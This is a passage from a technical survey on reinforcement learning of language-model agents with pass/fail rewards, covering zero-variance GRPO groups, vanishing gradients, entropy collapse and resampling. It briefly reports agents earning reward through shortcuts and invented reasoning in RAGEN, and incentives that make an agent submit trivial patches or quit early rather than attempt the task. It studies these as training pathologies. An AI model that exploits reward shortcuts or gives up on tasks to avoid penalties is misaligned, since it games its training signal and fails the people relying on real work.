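The most systematic measurements come from mathematics, where He, Sun and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using groups of eight attempts. Between 28% and 45% of the groups had zero reward variance, and the smallest model had the highest share. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct.

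That total of 40% is surprisingly high because the researchers had chosen problems that this same model solved 30% to 50% of the time. At a fixed success rate in that range, the formula predicts that at most 6% of groups would have zero variance. Training raises the success rate on many problems, which can explain some of the all-correct groups. The all-wrong groups are harder to explain, though the success rates used for the selection may have been inaccurate or measured under different conditions. Either way, choosing problems of medium difficulty beforehand did not prevent many groups from being all correct or all wrong.

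Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, runs with a higher share of zero-variance groups in the first 100 steps tended to have lower final accuracy. This share accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. It is a useful warning sign, but the correlation does not show how much the groups themselves lowered accuracy, because a small model given difficult problems will produce more failed groups and finish with a lower score whatever the algorithm does with those groups.

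*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in another run on mathematics, with groups of eight, the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% at the end. None of these runs used tasks that take an agent many hours. Unless the developer starts with a very capable agent, the formula predicts a much higher share for such tasks than in any of these runs, nearly all of it from groups in which every attempt fails.

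### Crashes and timeouts that count as failures

A training program may also record a reward of 0 when a server crashes or the test program never runs. This adds false failures to the group.

On a hard task, false failures reduce an already low success rate. If the agent would pass 6.25% of the time but a fifth of all attempts crash for unrelated reasons, the recorded rate is 5%, and the chance that a group of eight contains at least one pass falls from 40% to 34%. A crash that destroys the only pass in a group leaves an all-fail group. On an easy task, a crash can make an all-pass group look mixed. If seven attempts pass and the eighth crashes, GRPO gives the crashed attempt an advantage of −2.65, and the update discourages everything the agent did in that attempt, even if it was about to pass.

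Longer attempts are more exposed to such faults. If the chance of a server fault is 1% each hour, a 12-hour attempt has an 11% chance of being hit. Time limits cause a related problem. Wang, Zhou and colleagues note that giving the same failure reward to every attempt that runs out of time hides how much of the task each one completed. They also distinguish a missing result from a real reward of 0, and their system trains on a group only after its attempts have valid results.

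Pu and colleagues score an attempt 0 if the agent caused the failure, for example by writing an infinite loop or using up its own memory. If the server caused it, they remove the attempt before calculating the mean and standard deviation, which makes the group smaller. They can't always tell which caused a failure, because the agent runs its own code inside the environment. Training runs levelled off at about 47% of AppWorld tasks before they stabilised their servers, and comparable runs afterwards reached 73% to 74%. They did not record how many attempts they removed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from eliminating false failures and how much from losing fewer attempts.

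## Is the weak signal a fault of GRPO or of the pass/fail result itself?

Changing GRPO's formula helps only a little, because rare success causes two separate problems. A limited number of attempts often includes no pass, and the true gradient, which is the average over unlimited attempts, is usually small as well. GRPO gets no update from a group where every attempt fails, though an algorithm with a different baseline might.

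### The gradient with unlimited attempts

The success rate is the total probability of all the attempts that pass. Let *P*(τ) be the probability that the policy produces a particular attempt τ, and let *g*(τ) be the gradient of log *P*(τ). This is the direction in which to change the weights to make that whole attempt more likely, and it equals the sum over tokens in the policy-gradient formula. The gradient of *P* is *P* times *g*, so

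$$\nabla p=\sum_{\tau\ \text{passes}}P(\tau)\,g(\tau)=p\;\mathbb{E}\left[g(\tau)\mid\text{pass}\right]$$

The second step holds because passing attempts make up a share *p* of all attempts. The gradient of the success rate is therefore *p* times their average direction. If that average is about equally large for two tasks, a task the agent passes once in 256 attempts has a gradient 1/128 as large as one it passes half the time. No choice of baseline changes this, because a baseline doesn't change the average update.

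The average direction can also grow as tasks get longer, because a passing attempt at a long task contains more correct steps to reinforce. In the step model, suppose a single weight controls the agent's reliability at every step, through the usual S-shaped (logistic) function. The average direction is then *h*(1 − *q*), and the gradient is

$$\frac{dp}{dw}=h\,(1-q)\,q^{h}$$

For an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, the gradient is 0.09 on a 10-step task, 0.37 on a 100-step task, 0.033 on a 500-step task and 0.0004 on a 1,000-step task. It is modest on the shortest task because the agent has little left to improve there. Beyond about 100 steps, it shrinks toward zero because the success rate falls exponentially while the number of steps to reinforce grows only linearly.

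A small gradient does not necessarily stop training, because an algorithm with the exact gradient direction could take larger steps. But when passes are rare, the direction is also hard to estimate, and larger steps magnify the errors in that estimate.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly compensates for a small gradient. In a very large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the average update becomes

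$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[g(\tau)\mid\text{pass}\right]$$

When *p* is small, the division increases the update by a factor of about 1/√*p*. The table gives the factor that multiplies the average direction of the passing attempts.

| Success rate | Without the division | With the division, in very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.58 |
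| 6.25% | 0.063 | 0.26 |
| 0.4% (1 in 256) | 0.004 | 0.063 |

Without the division, the 50% task has 128 times the weight of the hardest task. With it, the ratio is 16.

Groups of ordinary size get much less of this boost. When one attempt in a group of *n* passes, the standard deviation is √(*n* − 1)/*n*, however low the true success rate *p* is. Dividing by it multiplies the update by 3.0 in a group of eight and by 5.7 in a group of 32, compared with the 16 that the formula gives at a success rate of 1 in 256. The share of groups with a pass also falls in proportion to *p*, so the average update over many small groups does too. To get the full boost, a developer would need groups of several hundred attempts.

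GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards magnifies noise by the same factor as the signal. For a single task, this works much like a higher learning rate. Its main effect is to change how much weight each task in a batch gets relative to the others.

### How many attempts it takes to find the direction

The noise matters because training always works from a finite sample. Suppose an algorithm averages the updates from *N* attempts at a hard task. Each attempt contributes its direction *g* with probability *p*, and almost nothing otherwise. The squared length of the average contribution is then proportional to *p*², while its variance is roughly proportional to *p*, or to *p*/*N* after averaging. The ratio of the two, called the signal-to-noise ratio, is proportional to

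$$\mathrm{SNR}\ \propto\ N\,p$$

Motwani and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of their chained problems. They assume that an attempt passes only if every step is right, that the chance of getting each step right stays between two fixed limits, and that each position in the chain has its own weights as well as shared ones. They use the exact success rate as the baseline and do not divide by the standard deviation, so the result does not depend on how GRPO uses groups of attempts.

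They also calculate that, with the best step size, one update guarantees the improvement that an exact gradient would guarantee, divided by 1 + 1/SNR. An SNR of 1 therefore halves the guaranteed improvement, and an SNR of 0.01 reduces it to about 1%. Holding the SNR constant requires a number of attempts proportional to 1/*p*, which under their assumptions grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

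The improvement from an exact gradient also shrinks in proportion to *p*². With a constant failure rate, going from the 16-hour task (1 in 256) to a 32-hour task (1 in 65,536) would require 256 times as many attempts per update, and each update would produce about 1/65,000 as much improvement. The improvement may shrink less than this, because the proof uses the same step-size limit everywhere, and larger steps might be safe where the success rate hardly changes. The exponential growth in attempts also depends on the assumption of a constant failure rate, and the number needed would rise more slowly for agents like METR's.

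The ratio may be worse for real agents than the formula implies. Two passing attempts at a coding task can differ in thousands of tokens that had no effect on the result, so their directions differ too. These differences add noise that the simplified model, with one right-or-wrong outcome per step, leaves out.

When Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct only on chains of five problems, its success rate on those chains fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. This fits the theory, but the rarity of successes can't be the whole explanation. A second run used an equal mix of chains of one to five problems, which gave the model plenty of easy successes, and its success rate on chains of five fell to 0%.

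Longer tasks require much less additional training when rewards arrive along the way. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, had a model label handwritten digits and rewarded it after each one. They made the algorithm spread the credit for each reward over many earlier actions, up to a horizon of 256. The number of digits the model needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the horizon. In this experiment, a long horizon made it harder to tell which action earned a reward, but the model could still earn rewards as often as before. In the chained problems, the training needed grows exponentially because the model gets no reward unless every step is right.

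### Gradients that vanish even when passes are common

The identity's second factor, the average direction of the passing attempts, can also be close to zero. This happens when passing attempts do not differ systematically from failing ones.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a case. A model sees the links of two separate chains, in scrambled order, and a starting point on one of them. It moves from point to point until it reaches the end of either chain, and it passes if that is the end of the chain it started on. The untrained model has a slight bias toward moving forward but sometimes jumps to the other chain. When it starts far from the end, it almost always makes a long jump before it finishes, after which it is equally likely to reach either end, so it passes about half the time by luck.

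If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour provably stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling more attempts would not help. With a 50% success rate, 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures. GRPO would give every attempt in those groups a nonzero advantage, but the advantages would be almost entirely noise.

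The theorem applies to a one-layer model without the usual nonlinear attention, in which training changes only the weights that determine what the model attends to. It also relies on tasks that a model can often pass by luck. An agent can rarely pass a software project's hidden tests by luck, so long coding tasks are closer to the chained problems, where passes are rare but informative.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a task where lucky passes are rarer. The model has to apply a list of *L* operations, in order, to a starting state. It can already apply each operation but has to learn which one comes next, and at first it attends to all of them equally. Beyond a critical length, it ends in the right state about one time in *d*, where *d* is the number of possible states, so it does no better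 than guessing. This success rate does not fall as the list gets longer, but the gradient shrinks exponentially with *L*.

Huang and colleagues used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which doesn't use groups or divide by the standard deviation. They proved that the same model learns lists beyond the critical length when it is trained on the correct state after each operation. The model was therefore capable of the task, but the final result alone gave it almost no learning signal.

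A third result is closer to the agent setting. In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) consider a model that must select the relevant passages from a long document before answering a question. They assume that the expected reward depends only on which of the necessary passages the model selects. The gradient for selecting any one of these passages is then limited by the probability that the model has already selected the others that make it useful.

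For example, suppose a correct answer requires five passages and the model selects each one independently 30% of the time. It selects all of the other four only 0.8% of the time. The gradient for selecting the fifth is therefore at most 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.008, or about 0.0017, while a reward of 1 just for selecting that passage would give 0.21. A coding agent faces the same problem when a task requires five fixes, since a correct third fix gets no reward unless the other four are correct too. When Chen and colleagues trained models with GRPO and rewarded only the answer, the share of necessary passages that the models found soon stopped rising. It kept rising when they also rewarded the models for finding those passages.

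Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that even on a simple chain of states, the policy gradient can be exponentially small in the chain's length while the policy is still far from optimal. Chen and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Razin and colleagues that linked vanishing gradients to a small standard deviation of the rewards. This is because the gradient is the covariance between the reward and the direction *g*, which can't be large if the reward hardly varies. For a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 0.06 at a success rate of 1 in 256. In the two-chain problem, the rewards vary as much as they can and the gradient still isn't useful, so a large standard deviation does not guarantee a useful gradient.

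### How much information one result carries

Information theory gives a limit that applies to any algorithm that learns only from the result. The average information in a pass/fail result, measured in bits, is at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A single pass/fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.34 bits at 6.25%, and 0.037 bits at 1 in 256. At that last rate, the results of 27 attempts together provide about 1 bit.

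Almost all of the information comes from the rare pass. If an agent passes 1 in 256 attempts, a pass carries 8 bits and a failure about 0.006. GRPO does discard some information when it skips a group of eight failures, about 0.045 bits, but those failures mainly show that the task is hard, not how to do it.

Ord used this limit to compare reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits late in pre-training. He guesses that the model o3 uses about a million output tokens to attempt a task near the limit of its ability, and a pass/fail result provides at most 1 bit for the whole attempt. He concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks provides about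 a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training does.

*bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, adds that the gap widens as success gets rarer, because the model can learn more from seeing the correct answer and less from a pass/fail result. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 100,000. It gains up to 16.6 bits if training shows it the correct word, but only about 0.0002 bits on average if it guesses a word and learns only whether the guess was right.

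These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns that a model may fall well short of them in either kind of training. He also notes that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use for most tasks, whereas a pass or fail is always relevant to the task in question.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) mainly argues that the relevance of the bits matters as well as their number. It notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, which would be hard to explain if only the number of bits mattered. It suggests that most of the bits in next-token training concern details irrelevant to the task, while every bit of reward bears on success. The post calls itself speculative and gives no measurements. It also accepts that the model needs a reasonable success rate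 before reinforcement learning begins, because otherwise hardly any attempts succeed and the reward provides almost no information.

The information limit applies only to the pass/fail result, and an attempt produces much more than that. A failed coding attempt may include an error message that names the missing function, or the output of a dozen test runs. The agent can use this text during the attempt, but an update based only on the final result does not train it to predict the error message or to remember what it found. The essay on Patel's website compares this with an entrepreneur who learns a great deal from running a company that fails, but very little of it from the single fact that the company failed. The limit therefore rules out fast learning from rare pass/fail results alone, but not from the other text the agent reads during the attempt.

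### Would a learned value function help?

The second model that PPO trains is called a value function. With a pass/fail reward, it estimates the chance of passing from any point in an attempt. An algorithm can then compare a single attempt with that estimate, without running a group of attempts and waiting for the slowest one to finish.

Even an all-fail set of attempts then produces an update. If the value function correctly predicts a success rate of 1 in 256 at the start, each failed attempt gets an advantage of −1/256 and each pass gets +255/256. But in the average update, failed attempts contribute only a share *p* of the gradient, where *p* is the success rate. Here, they make up 99.6% of the attempts and provide 0.4% of the gradient.

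Predictions made partway through an attempt are more useful. Suppose an agent reproduces a bug in 8% of its attempts, and passes in 5% of those and none of the others, for an overall success rate of 0.4%. A perfect value function would raise its prediction from 0.4% to 5% when the agent reproduces the bug, and the actions that led there would get credit even if the attempt later failed. About 49% of sets of eight attempts would include at least one that earns this credit, whereas only about 3% would include a pass.

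However, the value function must learn those percentages from results. Until the first pass, every attempt ends in 0, so the best prediction is 0 everywhere and every advantage is 0, just as in GRPO. A new value function may predict something else, such as 10%, and each failure would then produce a negative advantage. But that advantage would only reflect the prediction error, and the update would discourage whatever the agent happened to do. In the example, the agent passes once in 250 attempts on average, so the value function would need many hundreds of attempts to learn that reproducing the bug matters.

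A value function could learn sooner if it also trained on easier tasks, where passes are common. If reproducing a bug precedes success on those tasks too, the value function might predict a higher chance of success once the agent reproduces the bug on the hard task, even before the agent has ever passed it. This is the strongest argument for bringing value functions back, but there is little evidence for it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* claims that value functions perform worse than GRPO-style methods for language models, but gives no data. Hilton and colleagues trained agents with value functions on CoinRun, a video game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. Those agents reached the coin in most games for most of their training, so the experiment does not show what happens when success is rare.

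A value function also can't enlarge the true gradient. When its predictions are accurate, it removes noise from the updates without changing their average. In the two-chain problem, the true gradient is already close to zero, so training would barely change the model even with a perfect value function.

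## What happens to an agent's exploration while successes are rare?

An agent's success rate on a hard task can change before it first passes that task, because what it learns from other tasks in the batch can change how it behaves on this one. The calculations so far leave this out, treating the rate as fixed until the agent passes the task and learns from it. While a developer waits for that first pass, training may be making it less likely.

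An agent trained with GRPO explores only by sampling its tokens at random, so it can find a new solution only if the policy still gives some probability to every choice that leads there. Updates can lower that probability in three ways. Success on easy tasks can make the agent favor its usual approach more strongly on all tasks. A rare success on a hard task can reinforce accidental features of that attempt along with the useful ones. And when most attempts in a mixed group fail, much of the update pushes the agent away from what it tried without showing it what would work.

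### Policy entropy and the first success

Policy entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are. At one point in an attempt, after the text *s*, it is

$$H=-\sum_{j}\pi(j\mid s)\ln\pi(j\mid s)$$

where the sum covers every possible next token *j*. Researchers usually report an average over many tokens and tasks, in units called nats. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06, and a certain choice has 0.

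Suppose a hard task has three points where the agent must do something unusual, and it has a 20% chance of doing so at each. If everything else goes right, it passes 0.8% of its attempts, or 1 in 125. Training on other tasks then raises the odds of its usual choice at each point from 4:1 to 16:1. Entropy at each point falls from 0.50 to 0.22 nats, and the success rate falls to 1 in 4,913. The share of eight-attempt groups with at least one pass drops from 6% to 0.16%.

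On a task where the usual choice is right all three times, the same change raises the success rate from 51% to 83%. A fall in entropy is therefore not harmful in itself, and the average success rate can rise even as success on the hard task becomes very unlikely.

This narrowing can then reinforce itself. Fewer passes on the hard task mean fewer updates from it, so the easy tasks determine more of the training and may narrow the policy further. The updates also get smaller on average. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected squared size of the gradient at one choice, measured on the model's raw scores for each token, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. In the example, it falls from 0.32 to 0.11 because the agent mostly repeats the choice it already prefers, which changes little. The unusual choice would still produce a large update if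 it appeared in a passing attempt, but the agent now makes it less often.

*STARE* (2026) derives a similar loop from a simplified model of GRPO, in which each fall in entropy strengthens the pressure for the next. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes one in real training runs. Models that had gone through more supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) before GRPO lost more entropy during GRPO. According to the paper, the rewards within a group then stopped varying and the gradient vanished. The models could apparently still reach most correct solutions but had become much less likely to produce them. A DeepSeek model trained the same way avoided the loop. At step 200, its reward variance was about 12 times that of a heavily fine-tuned Qwen model.

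### How easy successes narrow the policy

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives the intuition that rewarding attempts the policy already favours concentrates it further, which lowers entropy, while rewarding unlikely attempts spreads it out, which raises entropy. Passes on easy tasks mostly come from attempts the policy already favours, and they are far more common than passes on hard tasks. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds that tokens whose updates lower entropy consistently outweigh those whose updates raise it.

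The best-known measurements are by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms, including GRPO, and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between the two fits

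$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where *R* is performance on held-out problems and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. When entropy reaches 0, performance reaches *b* − *a*, and the formula allows no further gain. Over the low entropies typical of these models the curve is almost straight, which is why the two percentages are so close.

The formula describes ordinary training, but later work shows that a model can improve without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on an instruction-following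 test. We can therefore infer little from entropy alone about how well a model performs on a given task.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a more general formula, in which the gap to the best achievable performance is proportional to *e* raised to the power *H*/κ. The value of κ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one, and κ = 1 gives the formula of Cui and colleagues. Here *H* is the entropy of the choice between whole strategies, which differs from the token-averaged entropy that a training program may log.

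The same paper gives a simple model of how easy tasks crowd out hard ones. The agent picks one of several strategies with probability *w*, and uses the same probabilities on every task. Training multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the strategy's average success rate *f*:

$$w_j\ \propto\ w_j^{(0)}\,e^{\tau f_j}$$

Here *w*⁽⁰⁾ is the probability before training and τ is the amount of training. Suppose one strategy solves 90% of the tasks and only a second strategy solves the other 10%, the hard tasks. An agent that uses the first strategy 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time has an average success rate of 74%. At τ = 2, the average is up to 86%, but the success rate on the hard tasks is down from 20% to 5%. The share of groups of eight attempts at those tasks that include at least one pass is down from 83% to 33%.

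Liu proves that when each strategy solves some tasks that no other strategy solves, any update that raises the average success rate lowers the rate on at least one task. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every task, the agent can improve without such a loss. The theorem also depends on the agent choosing its strategy without regard to the task. A real agent reads the task first and can learn to write a reproduction script for one kind of bug and skip it for another. At the opposite extreme, where every task has its own separate policy, Liu shows that exact updates never lower any success rate. Real agents fall between these extremes, and nobody has measured where.

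Training on short and long tasks together improved results on the longest tasks in one experiment but not in another. A small model that Motwani and colleagues trained on a mixture of short and long arithmetic chains no longer solved any of the longest chains, even though it often succeeded on easy ones. In ALFWorld, training on tasks of all lengths greatly improved a small model's results on the longest. One likely reason for the difference is that short and long household tasks share many actions, whereas long arithmetic chains require something extra that is not rewarded in training on single problems.

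### Copying the accidents of a rare success

The update from a single successful attempt reinforces its incidental actions along with the useful ones. This may raise the policy's entropy at first, because it makes unlikely actions more likely. But until another success helps distinguish the useful actions from the incidental ones, the agent acts on a policy shaped by both.

The closest evidence from agents is what Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap in *RAGEN*. They trained agents in four environments. Bandit offers a single choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes around a grid, and a wrong push can be impossible to undo. Frozen Lake is a grid on which moves sometimes take the agent in an unintended direction, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three and 3 billion for WebShop.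 In each round, the agent made 16 attempts at each of eight starting situations, with at most five turns per attempt. Badly formatted output received a small penalty.

In Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. Early in Bandit training, the agents reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later they repeated the same phrases. WebShop agents, which earned high rewards from the start, did not collapse. The table gives the training steps at which the warning signs appeared. The two reward columns come from PPO runs.

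| Environment | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | falls sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest near step 70 | peaks at step 120 | step 170 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | step 110 |

In two of the three environments, attempts began to score alike well before the average reward dropped. The gradient spikes came with the drop or after it, and runs were unlikely to recover from them. Entropy was a less consistent warning sign. Wang and colleagues list a drop in entropy among the signs of the trap, but it also declined steadily in a healthy Frozen Lake run. In the GRPO runs that collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban, it rose quickly or fluctuated.

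The researchers then trained only on the starting situations where the agent's rewards varied most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it for the length of the run. GRPO benefited only modestly. This kind of filter also removes every task on which all attempts fail, so it can protect what the agent has learned but doesn't help it reach a first success.

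The researchers suspect that training too strongly reinforced shortcuts that had earned rewards. They found that some attempts with incoherent or invented reasoning still scored well, and the final reward gave no way to distinguish these from attempts with sound reasoning. This fits the idea that training reinforces accidental features of lucky attempts, but the researchers did not trace any repeated phrase back to a particular lucky attempt. Successes were also more common in these small games than they are on very long tasks.

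An agent can also stop exploring usefully while its entropy stays high. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found agents whose reasoning varied between attempts but hardly depended on the task. They sorted tasks into six groups by how much rewards varied between attempts at the same task. The part of the gradient from rewards shrank as this variation fell, while the part from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus stayed about the same. Where attempts scored alike, most of the update therefore came from those two terms, which act on every attempt in the same way, whatever the task requires.

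To track the problem, they measured how easily one could tell which task a piece of reasoning came from. One version of this measure correlated with final performance at +0.39, while entropy correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. A developer who sees stable entropy on a hard task therefore can't assume that the agent is still trying different approaches.

### Updates made mostly of failures

When passes are rare, most of the attempts that affect an update are failures. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO* (Hysteretic Policy Optimization), calculate the ratio. For a success rate *p* and groups of *n*, the number of attempts with a negative advantage for each one with a positive advantage is on average

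$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{1-(1-p)^{n-1}}{1-p^{\,n-1}}$$

In groups of eight, the average number of attempts with a negative advantage for each attempt with a positive one is 2.6 at a success rate of 25%, 5.5 at 6.25% and 6.9 at 1 in 256. This ratio can't exceed 7, because an attempt only gets a negative advantage if at least one other attempt in its group passes. In groups of 32, the ratio can be as high as 31.

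Failed attempts outnumber passes, but before any adjustment for length or clipping, their total weight in the update is no greater. They also carry less information about what to do. Suppose the agent makes one wrong edit 60% of the time, another wrong edit 39% of the time and the right edit 1% of the time. A single update that penalises the first edit might change these figures to 41%, 58% and 1%. Most of the probability taken from the first edit goes to the other wrong edit, because the standard formula raises the alternatives roughly according to how likely they already are.

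Sana and colleagues tracked the balance between passes and failures while training small models on single-answer tasks. Early in training, failures outnumbered passes among the attempts with nonzero advantages. Measuring the gradients from passes and failures separately would have taken a lot of compute, so they estimated each group's contribution from the size of its terms in the training objective. They also varied the weight on failures while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to diagnose faults in 5G networks. The final score was 0.72 with failures at full weight, 0.83 at 60% weight, and 0.71 at zero weight, where the average answer had shrunk to 16 tokens. Failures evidently helped the model learn, but giving them full weight limited its improvement. The models were not agents working over many turns, and the experiment does not show whether the failures harmed exploration or slowed learning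 in some other way.

Penalising failures can raise or lower a policy's entropy. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), penalising a likely token in a failed answer flattens the distribution and tends to raise entropy, while penalising an unlikely one concentrates the policy further. In the mathematics experiments by Jin and colleagues, tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of entropy collapse. Reinforcing successes is therefore a better-supported explanation for a narrowing policy than penalising failures.

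### A software-repair agent that shrank to four tokens

The most extreme collapse among these examples happened on long coding tasks. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects. The agent typed commands in a sealed copy of each project and received a pass/fail reward. Within 30 training steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens, while the training program kept running normally.

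Verma blames a combination of the pass/fail reward, the low success rate and the clipping setting. Clipping limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With the usual symmetric setting, GRPO stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by 20%. A token at 1% therefore stops at about 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Jin and colleagues found that in mathematics, raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% prevented the collapse and increased entropy.

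The run also had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, updated all of the model's weights, and used few tasks, all of which could have contributed to the collapse. Jin and colleagues found that entropy falls further when training data is less varied. The low success rate can't have caused the collapse by itself, because a group in which every attempt fails has no effect in GRPO. The collapse must have come from the few groups with both successes and failures, or from something else in the training program, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step regardless of the rewards.

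Five further runs did not settle the cause of the collapse. Verma says each changed one thing, but most changed several. The second run added a KL penalty and a limit on the updates that lower entropy most, and it did not collapse. A later run with more tasks and a constant learning rate collapsed again at around step 20. The last run combined a falling learning rate with stronger limits and partial credit for activity such as running commands and producing a patch. It stayed stable for 146 steps, but its average reward fell from 0.196 to 0.181, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Preventing the collapse kept the agent producing full attempts but did not teach it to fix more bugs. All this comes from one practitioner's runs with one model, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

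### Does a pass/fail reward teach an agent to give up?

A plain pass/fail reward does not favour giving up early, because an agent earns 0 whether it stops after four tokens or works for 12 hours and fails. Verma nevertheless interprets the four-token outputs as the model "retreating from a task it couldn't win".

When successes are rare, the reward hardly discourages an agent from quitting early. An agent that passes once in 256 attempts loses an average of only 1/256 of a reward by quitting at the start. Even a small penalty on long attempts can outweigh that. Pu and colleagues, for example, gave −0.2 to software-repair attempts that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch. An agent that immediately submits a trivial patch gets 0 instead. At a success rate of 1 in 256, submitting the trivial patch is better than working on the bug if working carries more than a 2% risk of the penalty.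 At a success rate of 25%, working on the bug is better whatever the risk.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes such a penalty more powerful. If seven attempts in a group earn 0 and one runs out of time and earns −0.2, the seven get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. The advantages would be the same if seven attempts had fixed the bug and one had failed.

Rewarding passes can also make an agent's attempts shorter. The original GRPO formula reinforces each token in a short passing attempt more strongly than each token in a long one. Passes in a mixed batch also come mostly from easier tasks, which usually take fewer steps, and the agent may then finish early on tasks that need more work. But the same formula discourages quitting in one respect, because it penalises each token of a short failure more than each token of a long one.

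Outputs got shorter in several of these experiments. In *RAGEN*, the reasoning at each turn of Sokoban shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. The network-fault model that learned only from its passes cut its answers to 16 tokens and still scored 0.71, while GRPO scored 0.73 with answers averaging 729 tokens. A short guess was often good enough on that task, but it almost never fixes a real bug. Shorter attempts can also be a sign of efficiency, which may be why the coding agent of Mehta and colleagues took fewer steps after training.

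None of these researchers counted how often an agent stopped on a task it would have passed by continuing, so the claim that rare success leads agents to quit early is an inference from the arithmetic and from shrinking outputs. A developer could test it by resuming a sample of the attempts the agent ended early and counting how many then pass.

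## Can resampling, or more attempts per task, restore the signal?

A developer can keep the pass/fail reward and change how the training program samples attempts. The program can discard zero-variance groups and draw new ones until the batch is full, or it can run more attempts at each task so that fewer groups have zero variance. Both methods work for an agent that already passes its tasks occasionally, but neither makes a pass more likely. On a task the agent almost never solves, the first pass still takes about 1/*p* attempts, where *p* is the probability that an attempt passes.

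### Redrawing groups until the batch is full

DAPO, an open-source training system that Yu, Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, replaces zero-variance groups by a method called dynamic sampling. The program fills each batch in a loop:

1. Draw a task, run *n* attempts at it and score them.
2. If all the attempts passed or all failed, discard the group. Otherwise, add it to the batch.
3. Repeat until the batch holds the required number of mixed groups.
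4. Calculate the advantages, update the policy and start a new batch.

The cost depends on the signal coverage *P*, the probability that a group is mixed. Let *N* be the average number of groups the program draws for each one it keeps. It always draws at least one, and with probability 1 − *P* it discards that group and is back where it started. Therefore

$$N=1+(1-P)\,N\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N=\frac{1}{P}$$

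At a success rate of 1 in 256, the program therefore draws about 32 groups of eight for each one it keeps. At 10%, Deng and colleagues put the figure at only 1.76. The figure is the same at 90% as at 10%, so it also rises once the agent has mastered its tasks, reaching about 13 at a success rate of 99%.

The replacements come mostly from tasks the agent can already do. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 25% and the other half a success rate of 1 in 256. About 90% of the groups on the easier tasks are mixed, but only 3% on the hard tasks. To collect 64 mixed groups, the program has to draw about 138 groups, half of them on hard tasks. It keeps about 62 groups on easier tasks and two on hard ones. If the agent never passed the hard tasks, all 64 would be on easier tasks.

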